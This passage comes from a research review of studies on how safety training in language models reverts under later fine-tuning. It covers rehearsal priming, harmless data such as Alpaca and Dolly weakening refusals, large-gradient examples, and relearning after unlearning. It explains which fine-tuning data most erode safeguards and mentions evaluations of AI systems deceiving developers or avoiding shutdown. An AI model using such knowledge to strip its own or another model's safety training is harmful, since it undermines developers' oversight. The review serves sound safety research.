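Misalignment was also easy to reverse. The researchers first trained models on incorrect or harmful advice to produce emergent misalignment. When they retrained the models on correct advice, the misalignment rate dropped steeply within a few steps. The test has only 44 prompts, so each measurement is imprecise, but the drop was large.

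This result is evidence against the idea that safety training is fragile because models are especially inclined to produce harmful replies. If they were, a model trained to be harmful should have been hard to correct, but recently trained behaviour was easy to remove whether it was safe or harmful. Elasticity and the theory of Huang and colleagues are both consistent with this result, so it doesn't help decide between them.

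### Narrow and varied alignment data

The theory of Huang and colleagues also predicts that alignment comes undone faster when the model's safe replies are very similar to each other. To test this, the researchers built four sets of safe replies to the same harmful prompts, which came from a benchmark named HEx-PHI:

- one fixed refusal sentence for every prompt
- a random choice among ten refusal sentences
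- replies that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt
- the same Qwen3-8B replies, rewritten in ten styles such as playful, poetic and technical

Researchers aligned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on datasets that differed in variety, then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe replies or the Alpaca instruction dataset. More varied alignment data gave higher safety rates at the end of the first stage. In the second stage, models aligned on narrower data lost safety faster, even when the researchers compared models at points where their safety rates were equal.

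Matching the models on safety rate makes this stronger evidence than comparing raw curves, because two models with the same safety rate can fall by the same amount. The difference in speed must therefore come from something the safety rate doesn't capture. Variety could explain it, but the four sets also differ in other ways. A fixed refusal has about ten tokens and ignores what the user asked, while Qwen3-8B's replies are written for particular prompts and are probably much longer, so the model gets more training signal from each of them. The comparison between the original replies and their restyled versions is cleaner because both respond to the specific prompt, and the comparison between one refusal sentence and ten is also cleaner.

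The researchers also tested the models on the training prompts, so the ranking of how well models keep safe behaviour could differ on new prompts. A fixed refusal, for example, might generalize better or worse than a playful one.

Huang and colleagues chose Alpaca because it is unrelated to safety, so any decline in safety would mostly reflect the model's own tendency to rebound. Safety did decline, and it declined faster in models that had been aligned on narrow data. The Alpaca runs are especially relevant to people who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, since the dataset isn't designed to make a model unsafe.

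But these models had already trained on Alpaca in the warm-up, just before safety training, so this second stage put them back on the data that had produced the baseline. This makes a return to baseline less surprising than it would be with an unfamiliar harmless dataset, and the researchers' own results on repeated exposure suggest that the return should also be unusually fast. The speed of the decline may therefore not carry over to other harmless data. The earlier exposure to Alpaca doesn't explain why narrow alignment data did worse than varied data, because all four groups of models had the same warm-up.

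### What remains when the behaviour is back to baseline

In the most informative experiment, Huang and colleagues added a third stage. They trained a model in one direction, then in the opposite direction until its score returned to the baseline, and then in the original direction again. If the second stage had completely restored the baseline model, the length of the first stage should have no effect on the third.

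To find a starting point for the third stage, the researchers checked the score every 128 steps of the second stage until it came close to the baseline. They then tested every step in that window and picked one that scored within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline, or within 3 points for misalignment. The true scores were less well matched than these tolerances suggest, because a safety rate measured on 1,000 sampled replies has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and a misalignment rate measured on 44 prompts has a standard error of up to 7.5 points. But the errors should be about the same after short and long first stages, so they are unlikely to create a steady trend across three seeds and several tasks.

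The longer the first stage of training lasted, the faster the model relearned the same behaviour in the third stage. This held for safety, for misalignment and for film reviews in both directions. A model that had learned to give harmful advice and then returned to normal behaviour became misaligned again within a few steps of new training on bad advice.

The researchers call this rehearsal priming. Their explanation is that two models can give the same share of safe replies but prefer different ones. Suppose half of a model's replies are safe both before the first stage and after the second. Before the first stage, the safe replies might have been spread over many styles, but after the second, most of them resemble the first-stage data. The model already favours the replies that the third stage will teach, so it learns them sooner.

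To look for such a residue directly, they took Gemma-2-2B at the matched points and measured its average log-probability per token on the first-stage data. These are the results for the first of the three seeds:

| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Unfavourable reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |
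| Safe replies | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Bad advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

In every row, the text remained more probable than under the base model in the first column, even though the model's behaviour had returned to baseline. The other two seeds gave the same result. The values also rose steadily with the length of the first stage, except for bad advice, where the trend was noisy.

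The differences look small because they are averages per token. After 1,024 steps, the log-probability of safe replies was 0.335 nats per token above the base value. Over a 100-token reply, that adds up to 33.5 nats, which makes the reply more than 10¹⁴ times as probable as under the base model. Even so, the overall share of safe replies had returned to its starting level.

The row for bad advice comes closest to measuring how likely harmful responses are. The first stage of training made harmful text more probable, and training on good advice then restored normal behaviour. However, the bad advice was still 0.19 to 0.39 nats per token more probable than before the first stage. The model would have looked much like the original in a behavioural test, which is why Huang and colleagues recommend against auditing alignment by behaviour alone.

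It is less clear how much of this residue comes from the first stage. Training on unfavourable reviews in the second stage should also make favourable reviews more probable, since both are film reviews. The numbers are consistent with a large effect of this sort. With favourable reviews in the first stage, log-probability rises by 0.107 between the base model and the model with a 128-step first stage, and by only another 0.019 when the first stage is eight times longer. A longer first stage may also need a longer reversal, which would train the model on still more reviews. Measuring the first stage's contribution requires a control model trained only on the second-stage data.

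For safe replies, the length of the first stage accounts for more of the change. The rise is 0.224 at 128 steps and a further 0.111 by 1,024 steps. General familiarity with the text is a weaker explanation here, because Qwen3-8B wrote the safe replies and their style presumably differs from that of the unsafe replies in the second stage.

The residue is evidence against a full return to the base model, whichever stage produced it. When these models' behaviour matched the base model's, they were still some distance from it in compression rate, the measure that Ji and colleagues propose for elasticity. Huang and colleagues argue that the residue is compatible with some pull toward the pretrained distribution, but that a pull alone doesn't explain why the distance depends on the model's training history.

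The recovered fraction can't be calculated from these measurements because the researchers don't report the log-probability at the end of the first stage alongside the other values. If safe replies had risen from −1.376 to −0.90 in the first stage, the reversal would have undone less than a third of the change by lowering them to −1.04. If they had risen only to −1.00, it would have undone about a tenth. In either case, most of the change in likelihood would have remained even though the behaviour had completely reversed.

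Some of the faster relearning could come from remembering particular examples, because the researchers drew the data for the first and third stages from the same source. For film reviews, they seem to have used the same 8,192 texts. Using new examples of the same kind in the third stage would show whether the model had kept something more general.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

Ji and colleagues report that more positive training leads to a faster reversal. Huang and colleagues report that the return to baseline is rapid however long the first stage lasts. Both can be right, because the first result is about slope and the second is about the time taken to reach a threshold.

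Suppose that the baseline safety rate is 50%, that a short first stage raises it to 70% and a long one to 90%, and that both models are back at 50% after 40 steps. The first model has lost half a percentage point per step and the second a whole point. The model with more safety training therefore reverts twice as fast when measured by slope, although both take the same time to reach baseline. The steeper slope doesn't show that additional training made alignment more fragile, because the model with more training has a higher safety rate at every step until the end.

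If the model with more positive training ends up with a lower score, as in the crossing curves, it must have reached that score sooner, which would be faster by any definition. Huang and colleagues report no such effect, although they covered a similar range of first-stage training. In their likelihood measurements, the first stage ran from 128 to 1,024 steps, or about 2,000 to 16,000 examples if each step used 16, as their settings imply. Ji and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

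The warm-up may explain the difference. The models of Huang and colleagues had already learned from Alpaca how to answer instructions, so they had less to learn about the format from a longer first stage. The models of Ji and colleagues had to learn both the format and the behaviour from the positive examples. This is a guess, and it fits the safety data better than the film reviews, which look nothing like Alpaca. The experiments also extended training differently, since Ji and colleagues added new examples, while Huang and colleagues repeated the same ones in their longest runs.

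The clearest evidence that alignment training itself can affect the speed of reversal concerns its variety rather than its amount. Huang and colleagues found that, at equal safety rates, models trained on a single refusal sentence lost safety faster than models trained on varied replies. This suggests a more manageable problem than the finding of Ji and colleagues, which, taken at face value, might make a developer worry that additional safety training is counterproductive. A developer can add variety without training less.

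In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and safe fine-tuning over several rounds, starting from released chat models. Both kinds of training became less effective as the rounds went on, even though faster relearning might suggest that each stage leaves a residue that makes later reversals easier in both directions. The models' general abilities also declined.

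Zhang and colleagues measured a model's behavior at the end of each round, using the share of its replies to unsafe questions that a majority of three classifiers judged unsafe. Huang and colleagues instead measured how quickly a model moved from a matched starting score. A model could relearn quickly at first and still finish further from the target than in an earlier round, particularly if repeated training had damaged its ability to write good answers of any kind.

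## What ordinary fine-tuning does to suppressed harmful behaviour

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to summarise documents, write code or answer customers' questions, and their data contain nothing harmful. If models tend to return to their pretraining distribution whatever they train on next, as the elasticity claim implies, this kind of training should also bring back harmful behaviour. Most of the experiments that trained models in opposite directions can't test this, because their second-stage data taught the opposite behaviour directly.

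Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safety training. It led one model to give seriously harmful answers to nearly a third of dangerous requests, but had almost no effect on others. These studies scored replies or choices, so none shows directly whether harmful text became more probable.

### Harmless datasets in 2023

In 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how such fine-tuning affected the models' safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly. They also attached an image encoder to the Llama model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about pictures.

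The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, and includes models fine-tuned on small harmful datasets for comparison.

| Training data | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
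| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 91.8% |

Each model's starting values differ between datasets because the researchers used different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) for different datasets.

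Fine-tuning on Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples raised the share of seriously harmful replies only about a third as much as fine-tuning on ten harmful examples did. The Llama model still responded safely to most requests after being fine-tuned on Alpaca. Its average harmfulness score was 1.79, and the replies that didn't get the maximum score of 5 averaged about 1.2, so the model mostly either refused or complied fully.

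Training settings affected how much fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened safety. For the Llama model, Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). Raising the learning rate and using smaller batches generally weakened safety more. More passes over Alpaca didn't necessarily raise the share of harmful replies further, and the researchers suspect that overfitting had made the models worse at answering harmful requests. A low share of harmful replies after long training can therefore reflect lost ability rather than restored caution.

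Mixing refusals into the new data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of seriously harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, still four times the share before fine-tuning.

The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. A return to the pretraining distribution would also fit the results, but they didn't give the pretrained Llama 2 the same test, so we can't calculate how far the chat model moved toward that distribution.

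Harmless fine-tuning consistently weakened safety more on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on others. Qi and colleagues note that the safety data may have included few examples from these categories, or that the pretraining data may have been skewed towards them. If models do return to their pretraining distribution, the largest increases in harmful responses should come in the categories where the pretrained model is most harmful relative to the chat model. Testing this would only require giving the same 330 requests to the pretrained model.

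### Ordinary data and newer models

Three years later, Wang and colleagues used ordinary Alpaca data as a control and saw much less damage. They trained three newer chat models for 300 steps on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of the dataset. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A judge model then rated replies to three sets of harmful requests on the same 1-to-5 scale.

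| Model after ordinary Alpaca data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 1.01 before fine-tuning, so its score rose by only 0.12. The paper gives no starting scores for the other two tests. Scores on those tests may be higher only because the aligned models already answered some of the requests.

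Other ordinary data gave similar results. AdvBench scores were 1.04 after training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 1.06 after 1,000 school mathematics problems. Longer training on Alpaca didn't bring harmful behaviour back either, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model still scored 1.04 after 1,000 steps.

The same researchers found that harmless answers weakened safety much more when the model had a strong tendency to refuse the training prompts. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one such set of 1,000 examples cut its refusal rate on those prompts from 34.2% to 1.9% and raised its AdvBench score to 2.82. Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful content, flagged none of the training examples. Training the model not to refuse harmless prompts also made it more likely to comply with dangerous requests, as the similarity-kernel calculations had predicted.

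Ordinary Alpaca data contain few prompts that a safety-trained model would refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 3.0% of a separate sample of 200 Alpaca instructions before any fine-tuning. In a test on the smaller Llama model, which used 1,000 ordinary examples, the final score was 1.33 when a tenth of them were replaced with examples chosen to provoke refusals, 1.40 when half were replaced, and 2.47 when all were. A few refused prompts in an ordinary dataset would therefore probably do little harm.

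Wang and colleagues tried to confirm that training against refusals was the cause by training the model to refuse the same prompts. This model gave no harmful answers, but it also refused every ordinary instruction, so the test was uninformative. A second version, trained on more varied refusals, still refused 66.5% of ordinary instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the control failed.

The results also depend on when the model is tested. On some of the other harmless sets that Wang and colleagues built, harmful compliance rose early in training and then largely receded by step 300. The ordinary Alpaca runs showed no comparable rise. A single test partway through training could have made the specially built sets look much more damaging than they were in the end.

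### A long run with no reversion

An appendix to *Alignment Pretraining* describes a more direct test of elasticity. The researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they could compare each one with its own pretrained version. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

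All four then went through the same post-training. They first made two passes over 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. They then went through DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety.

The researchers tested the models with questions that describe a situation an AI might face and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. The situations involve, for example, deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The next table shows how often each model, after post-training and with no system prompt, chose the misaligned action, as a share of all questions. The last column gives the change in percentage points that would return the model fully to its pretrained level.

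| Pretraining data | Pretrained | After post-training | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | +9.8 |
| Little discussion of AI | 30.9% | 30.8% | +0.1 |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | +23.9 |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | −4.0 |

General damage to safety training should make every model worse, whereas a return to pretraining should make the third model much worse, leave the second unchanged and slightly improve the fourth.

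The researchers continued training on about 1.86 million conversations (about 728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks, using the same settings as in the supervised stage of post-training. When tested at several points during this run, the models generally stayed at the levels they had reached after post-training, whatever their pretraining data. The researchers report no evidence of the elasticity they had expected based on Ji and colleagues' experiments.

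The first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, reported the opposite. In a shorter run of about 120 million tokens, the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI returned to their pretrained levels. The longer run, on a slightly different mix of data, didn't reproduce this, and the researchers concluded that they had mostly read a pattern into noise. They hadn't yet worked out why the first result looked so clear.

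The longer run may have been too mild to test elasticity, despite its size. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in the last stage of pretraining and again during post-training, and the Python tasks came from the same family of datasets as the post-training conversations. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, and a model makes few errors on material it has already learned. Hundreds of millions of familiar tokens may therefore have changed these models less than a few thousand unfamiliar examples would have.

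However, fine-tuning on familiar data can still make a model less safe. Huang and colleagues' models trained on Alpaca, then went through safety training that changed how they answered, and lost safety when they trained on Alpaca again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the multiple-choice questions were part of post-training itself, so the models had learned them and the safe behaviour together. Training on those questions again therefore required little change in the models.

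The test may also be a poor measure of whether suppressed behaviour returns, because its questions concern how an AI should act, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned people misusing a model. Post-training had therefore suppressed little of what the questions measure. It had changed the scores of three of the four models by less than ten points, so only the model trained on documents about misaligned AI could move far back toward its pretrained score. The prompts were also worded differently for the pretrained and post-trained models, so the gaps in the table are approximate.

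When the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrow sets of bad advice, the share of misaligned choices on the same questions rose substantially, so the flat result after ordinary training is unlikely to come from a test that can't detect change. The flat result is good evidence that not all fine-tuning returns models to their pretrained behaviour, because the third model had almost 24 points to regain and regained almost none. It is much weaker evidence about whether refusals of dangerous requests survive ordinary fine-tuning, since the researchers didn't test refusals in this experiment.

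### Which harmless examples do the damage

If familiar data do little damage because the model makes few errors on them, the harmless examples that produce the largest errors should do the most damage. Consistent with this, Bach and colleagues found that the Dolly examples with the largest gradients moved models furthest from their aligned versions and made them the most unsafe. The next table gives the share of AdvBench replies that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe after training on 3,000 examples.

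| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Bach and colleagues also made random changes to each model's weights and measured how well safe behaviour survived them. Qwen kept 83% of its original score on this measure after training on the median examples, 73% after random ones and 62% after those with the largest gradients. Training on the largest-gradient examples therefore left its safety easier to disrupt, even by weight changes unrelated to the training data.

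The damaging examples have ordinary content but unusually short answers. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 near the median, and 201.7 in the group with the smallest gradients.

The answers with large gradients are also short, so it is hard to tell whether gradient size itself is the cause. Averaging a loss over tokens partly cancels their gradients, and more so in longer answers. If the tokens' gradients were independent, the size of the average would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the answer's length. Length alone would then make gradients about four times as large for answers of 11.5 tokens as for answers of 201.7. The measured difference was about twelvefold, so length could explain a substantial part of it. Comparing large and small gradients among answers of equal length would separate the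 effect of gradient size from that of length.

Fine-tuning on SST2's short film-review labels left harmful behaviour almost unchanged, so short answers don't always weaken safety. Dolly's short answers cover many kinds of task, which might change how a model answers in general, whereas SST2 teaches a single, easily recognised format that the model can keep separate from everything else.

In a longer experiment, Bach and colleagues trained models on four harmless datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They compared standard training with training on randomly chosen examples and on examples whose gradients were near the median. The figures below are the shares of replies to AdvBench prompts that were unsafe, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

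| Model | Standard training | Random selection | Gradients near the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Choosing examples by gradient preserved safety clearly better than choosing them at random, although the results varied a lot from stage to stage, especially for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients worked better still, reducing the three models' unsafe shares to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%. But it also lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so part of the protection may come from the models learning less.

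Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which keeps all the examples but shrinks any gradient above a limit. It lowered Qwen2.5's unsafe share only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They take this as evidence that the kind of example matters, not just the size of the updates it causes. But clipping normally acts on the combined gradient of a batch, so an example with a large gradient can still dominate the direction of the update. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, which undoes much of the shrinking. So the small benefit from clipping is weak evidence about what makes these examples damaging.

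### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory once their measures and amounts of data are side by side.

| Study and model | New data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, about 52,000 examples | Replies with the top harm score | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly, about 15,000 examples | Replies with the top harm score | 0.6% | 12.1% |
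| Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly, 3,000 random examples | Replies judged unsafe | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca, 1,000 examples | Average harm score | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, model with documents about misaligned AI | 1,857,677 familiar conversations | Misaligned choices | 26.9% | About the same |

A change looks smaller as an average score than as a percentage. If every reply scored either 1 or 5, a rise from 1.01 to 1.13 would mean that another 3% of replies had become fully harmful. Bach and colleagues measured a rise of 6.6 percentage points for the same model and the same 520 requests, which would be only about twice as large. The two studies used different judges, so this gap isn't very surprising.

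The number of different examples probably explains more of the gap between the 2023 results and Wang and colleagues' control. Qi and colleagues' Llama model was trained for one pass over Alpaca, which takes about 400 steps with batches of 128. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with batches of four, so their models processed only 1,200 examples, some of them twice. Qi and colleagues' model was therefore trained on over 40 times as many examples in a similar number of steps. Training the smaller Llama model for longer on the same 1,000 examples had no effect, so variety may matter more than repetition.

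The choice of fine-tuning examples can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had identified as damaging to safety, although their content was harmless. The model's AdvBench score rose to 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on 1,000 ordinary examples.

Learning rates don't explain the pattern by themselves. Wang and colleagues saw less damage than Qi and colleagues did with Llama, even though their learning rate was five times as high. The two rates aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only the matrices it adds to the model, while Qi and colleagues updated all the weights. LoRA doesn't protect a model either, since unsafe replies became common when Bach and colleagues used it at the same learning rate as Wang and colleagues in their four-dataset experiment.

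That experiment also makes it unlikely that newer models have become immune. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely changed after 1,000 Alpaca examples, but gave unsafe replies to 44.2% of requests on average over the course of fine-tuning on the four full datasets. Models do seem to differ, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest scores of the three models in both studies. An older model might also be more fragile if it refuses more harmless requests, because ordinary data would then contain more prompts that it would refuse and that fine-tuning trains it to answer. Llama-2-Chat was known for refusing too readily, but none of these studies counted how many Alpaca or Dolly prompts it refused before fine-tuning.

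The system prompt is another possible cause. Qi and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model with the system prompt they had used in its training. This is a fair way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but the familiar prompt may also have made the newly learned habit of answering more likely to appear. Testing the models under a different prompt would show how much of the damage depended on the training prompt.

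A fair comparison would train Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical samples of 1,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples, then test them with the same requests, prompts and judge. Testing the pretrained version of each model as well would show whether any loss of safety brought the fine-tuned model's behaviour closer to that of the pretrained one.

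## What a fast return shows about what safety training changed

When a model gives harmful replies again after a few dozen training steps, concluding that safety training had only hidden them requires a comparison with a model that never produced them. If that model needs more steps to learn such replies, this suggests that the safety-trained model had kept something that made relearning easier. Relearning studies nearly always measure how fast the replies came back, but far fewer measure how long a model that never had them would take.

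### The missing comparison

Experiments on image classifiers show that a network can appear to recover knowledge it never had. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) evaluates ways of making a classifier forget one class of image, and its tests include a network retrained from scratch without that class. After an existing relearning method was applied, this network recognised the missing class about 66% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On the larger TinyImageNet it reached about 85%, compared with 88% for the original network. The paper's own relearning method gave only 12% on CIFAR-10 but also reached 85% on TinyImageNet. Anyone who saw only the TinyImageNet results would conclude that the network had kept nearly everything about a class it had never seen.

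Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so the number of steps can't be used to tell whether a method hid information or removed it.

Ideally, the comparison model would have the same training on the same data, minus the output in question. A network with random weights is a worse comparison because it has learned nothing, so it may be slow to learn the output for unrelated reasons. Even with the ideal comparison, training against an output can push its probability far below what a model that never saw it would assign, so the probability has further to rise. A slow return is therefore weak evidence that training removed anything.

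### A grammar with known rules

Nobody knows exactly which internal structures a chat model uses to write a harmful reply, so it is hard to check what a fast return reflects. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the grammar that their networks learned. Each sequence has 16 tokens, generated by a tree with four levels of rules. Each symbol can expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of symbols on the level below. No two symbols share a pair, so the tokens determine the whole tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many for a network with 12.6 million weights to memorise.

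After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of each symbol's six expansions and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. The fine-tuning data left out the deleted rules without penalizing them, much as supervised refusal training leaves out harmful replies. The deleted rules' share of the output fell from one half to almost nothing. This drop happened first at the bottom level and took roughly five times as long at the top.

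To test whether the network still recognized the deleted rules, the researchers replaced an expansion in a sequence with a deleted one of the same meaning. The network's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token, barely changed. The two expansions remained synonyms in the hidden state for orders of magnitude more training steps than the deleted rules had taken to disappear from the output. During that time, the network could predict a valid continuation of a context containing deleted rules, but it hardly ever produced those rules itself. Even when the context used deleted rules half the time, nearly every rule below the top level in the continuation was a kept one, so a test based on prompting would have suggested that the deleted rules were gone.

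The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η. The optimiser, Adam, makes each weight's step roughly η in size, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps add up. If it is mostly noise, they partly cancel, as in a random walk. After t steps, a weight has moved by about

steady push: η · t, so a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η

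random noise: η · √t, so a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η²

A learning rate ten times lower should therefore make the output take ten times as long to disappear, and the representations a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and both predictions held. They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. The deleted rules' share then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before, so the continued suppression did not cause their decay.

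These two rules imply that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate suppresses an output while erasing less of the representations behind it. Suppression finishes after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and by then noise has moved the weights by an amount proportional to η · √(1/η), which is √η. With a learning rate 100 times lower, the output disappears just as completely, but the weights have drifted only a tenth as far. In the experiments, holding the weights near their pretrained values also delayed or prevented the loss of the representations, without slowing the suppression.

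### When relearning gave the right answer

Luo and colleagues could see when the representations decayed, so their single-seed comparison with a fresh network directly tests whether relearning speed shows if representations have survived. While the representations were intact, the upper three levels had a head start over a fresh network, and it was largest at the top level. After the representations decayed, the second and third levels recovered more slowly than in a fresh network. For these two levels, relearning speed correctly indicated whether the representations were intact, both before and after the decay.

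It gave the wrong answer at the bottom level, where the fine-tuned network never had a head start. At the top level, the fine-tuned network kept its advantage to the end, but this may have little to do with the deleted rules. A fresh network has to learn the lower levels before it can learn the top one, whereas the fine-tuned network still knew the half of the grammar it had kept using.

In a replication with natural language that used a better comparison, Luo and colleagues pretrained a network with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The network stopped producing French well before step 100. Its internal representations of French began to break down only after about step 100, when it started to lose the distinction between real and scrambled French sentences.

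The researchers then trained the network on both languages again and tracked its loss on a fixed set of French sentences, which measures how much probability the network assigns to them. When this retraining started from step 100 of the English training, French recovered almost immediately. When it started from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French did for a network trained only on English. That English-only network learned French faster than a network with random weights, presumably because the languages share much of their structure. If the researchers had compared the fine-tuned network only with one with random weights, they would have wrongly concluded that it had retained French.

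The bilingual result also shows that fine-tuning is not always superficial, since a thousand steps destroyed most of this small network's advantage. When the researchers trained code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single formatting style, the same separation between output and representations appeared only in some cases. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether a particular chat model's safety training stopped before its representations began to decay.

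The grammar network relearned more slowly after longer suppression, which seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' claim that more thoroughly aligned models return faster. Much of the conflict comes from the difference between measuring slope and measuring the time to reach a threshold. But that difference can't explain Ji and colleagues' crossing curves, and Luo and colleagues report nothing comparable. One possible reason is that the grammar network had seen all the kept rules in pretraining and so, unlike Ji and colleagues' models, had no new format to learn.

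Sampling the model's outputs would not have predicted these differences in relearning time. Once suppression was complete, deleted rules made up almost none of the output at any checkpoint where relearning started, but their likelihood was still falling. Two chat models that refuse every test prompt could differ in the same way.

### Networks with readable weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, compared the speed of return with what remained in the weights. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, each a small group of variables that must all be true. In such networks, the weights show directly which clauses the network encodes. The researchers then made each network stop detecting one target clause by one of three methods:

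- gradient ascent, which raises the loss on examples of the target clause
- a task vector, which subtracts the weight change that extra training on the clause would produce
- distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the original without any examples of the clause

The networks were then fine-tuned, and recovery time was measured as the number of passes through the data until a network again detected 80% of the target cases. The table gives medians for the runs that reached 80% within 60 passes. A change of 0 means the encoding stayed the same, and 1 means it no longer resembled the original.

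| Method | Change in encoding | Target clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Most relearning studies lack a comparison model that never learned the target. The distilled student is close to one, because it learned the other clauses but not the target clause. When trained on that clause alone, the student needed 17 passes to learn it, while the model that had undergone gradient ascent needed 7 to relearn it. The ten-pass difference is a reasonable estimate of how much training the retained encoding saved.

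The last column resembles benign fine-tuning, since the data never contained the target clause. Detection still returned in many networks, which is good evidence that gradient ascent and the task vector had left the knowledge in place. Kodama and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding, because almost all of the weight change lay along the line between the erased weights and the original ones. But their measure ignores the direction in which the weights moved along that line, and it was near its maximum even for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so most kinds of training would probably change their weights together. The measure is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding.

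Whether a suppressed output stays recoverable can depend on which weights were trained to suppress it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They then trained the networks to stop outputting one feature, and scored detection of that feature on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they froze the compressing half of the network during this second stage, resetting a single constant in the output layer afterward raised the score from 0.50 to 0.82. When the compressing half trained at the same rate as the rest, the same reset left the score at 0.50.

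A different repair in the frozen networks increased the output, but mostly when the feature was absent. Samanta and colleagues therefore require a recovered output to respond to the right inputs. The same standard makes sense for chat models, which can stop refusing without giving harmful replies.

### What preference training left in a small language model

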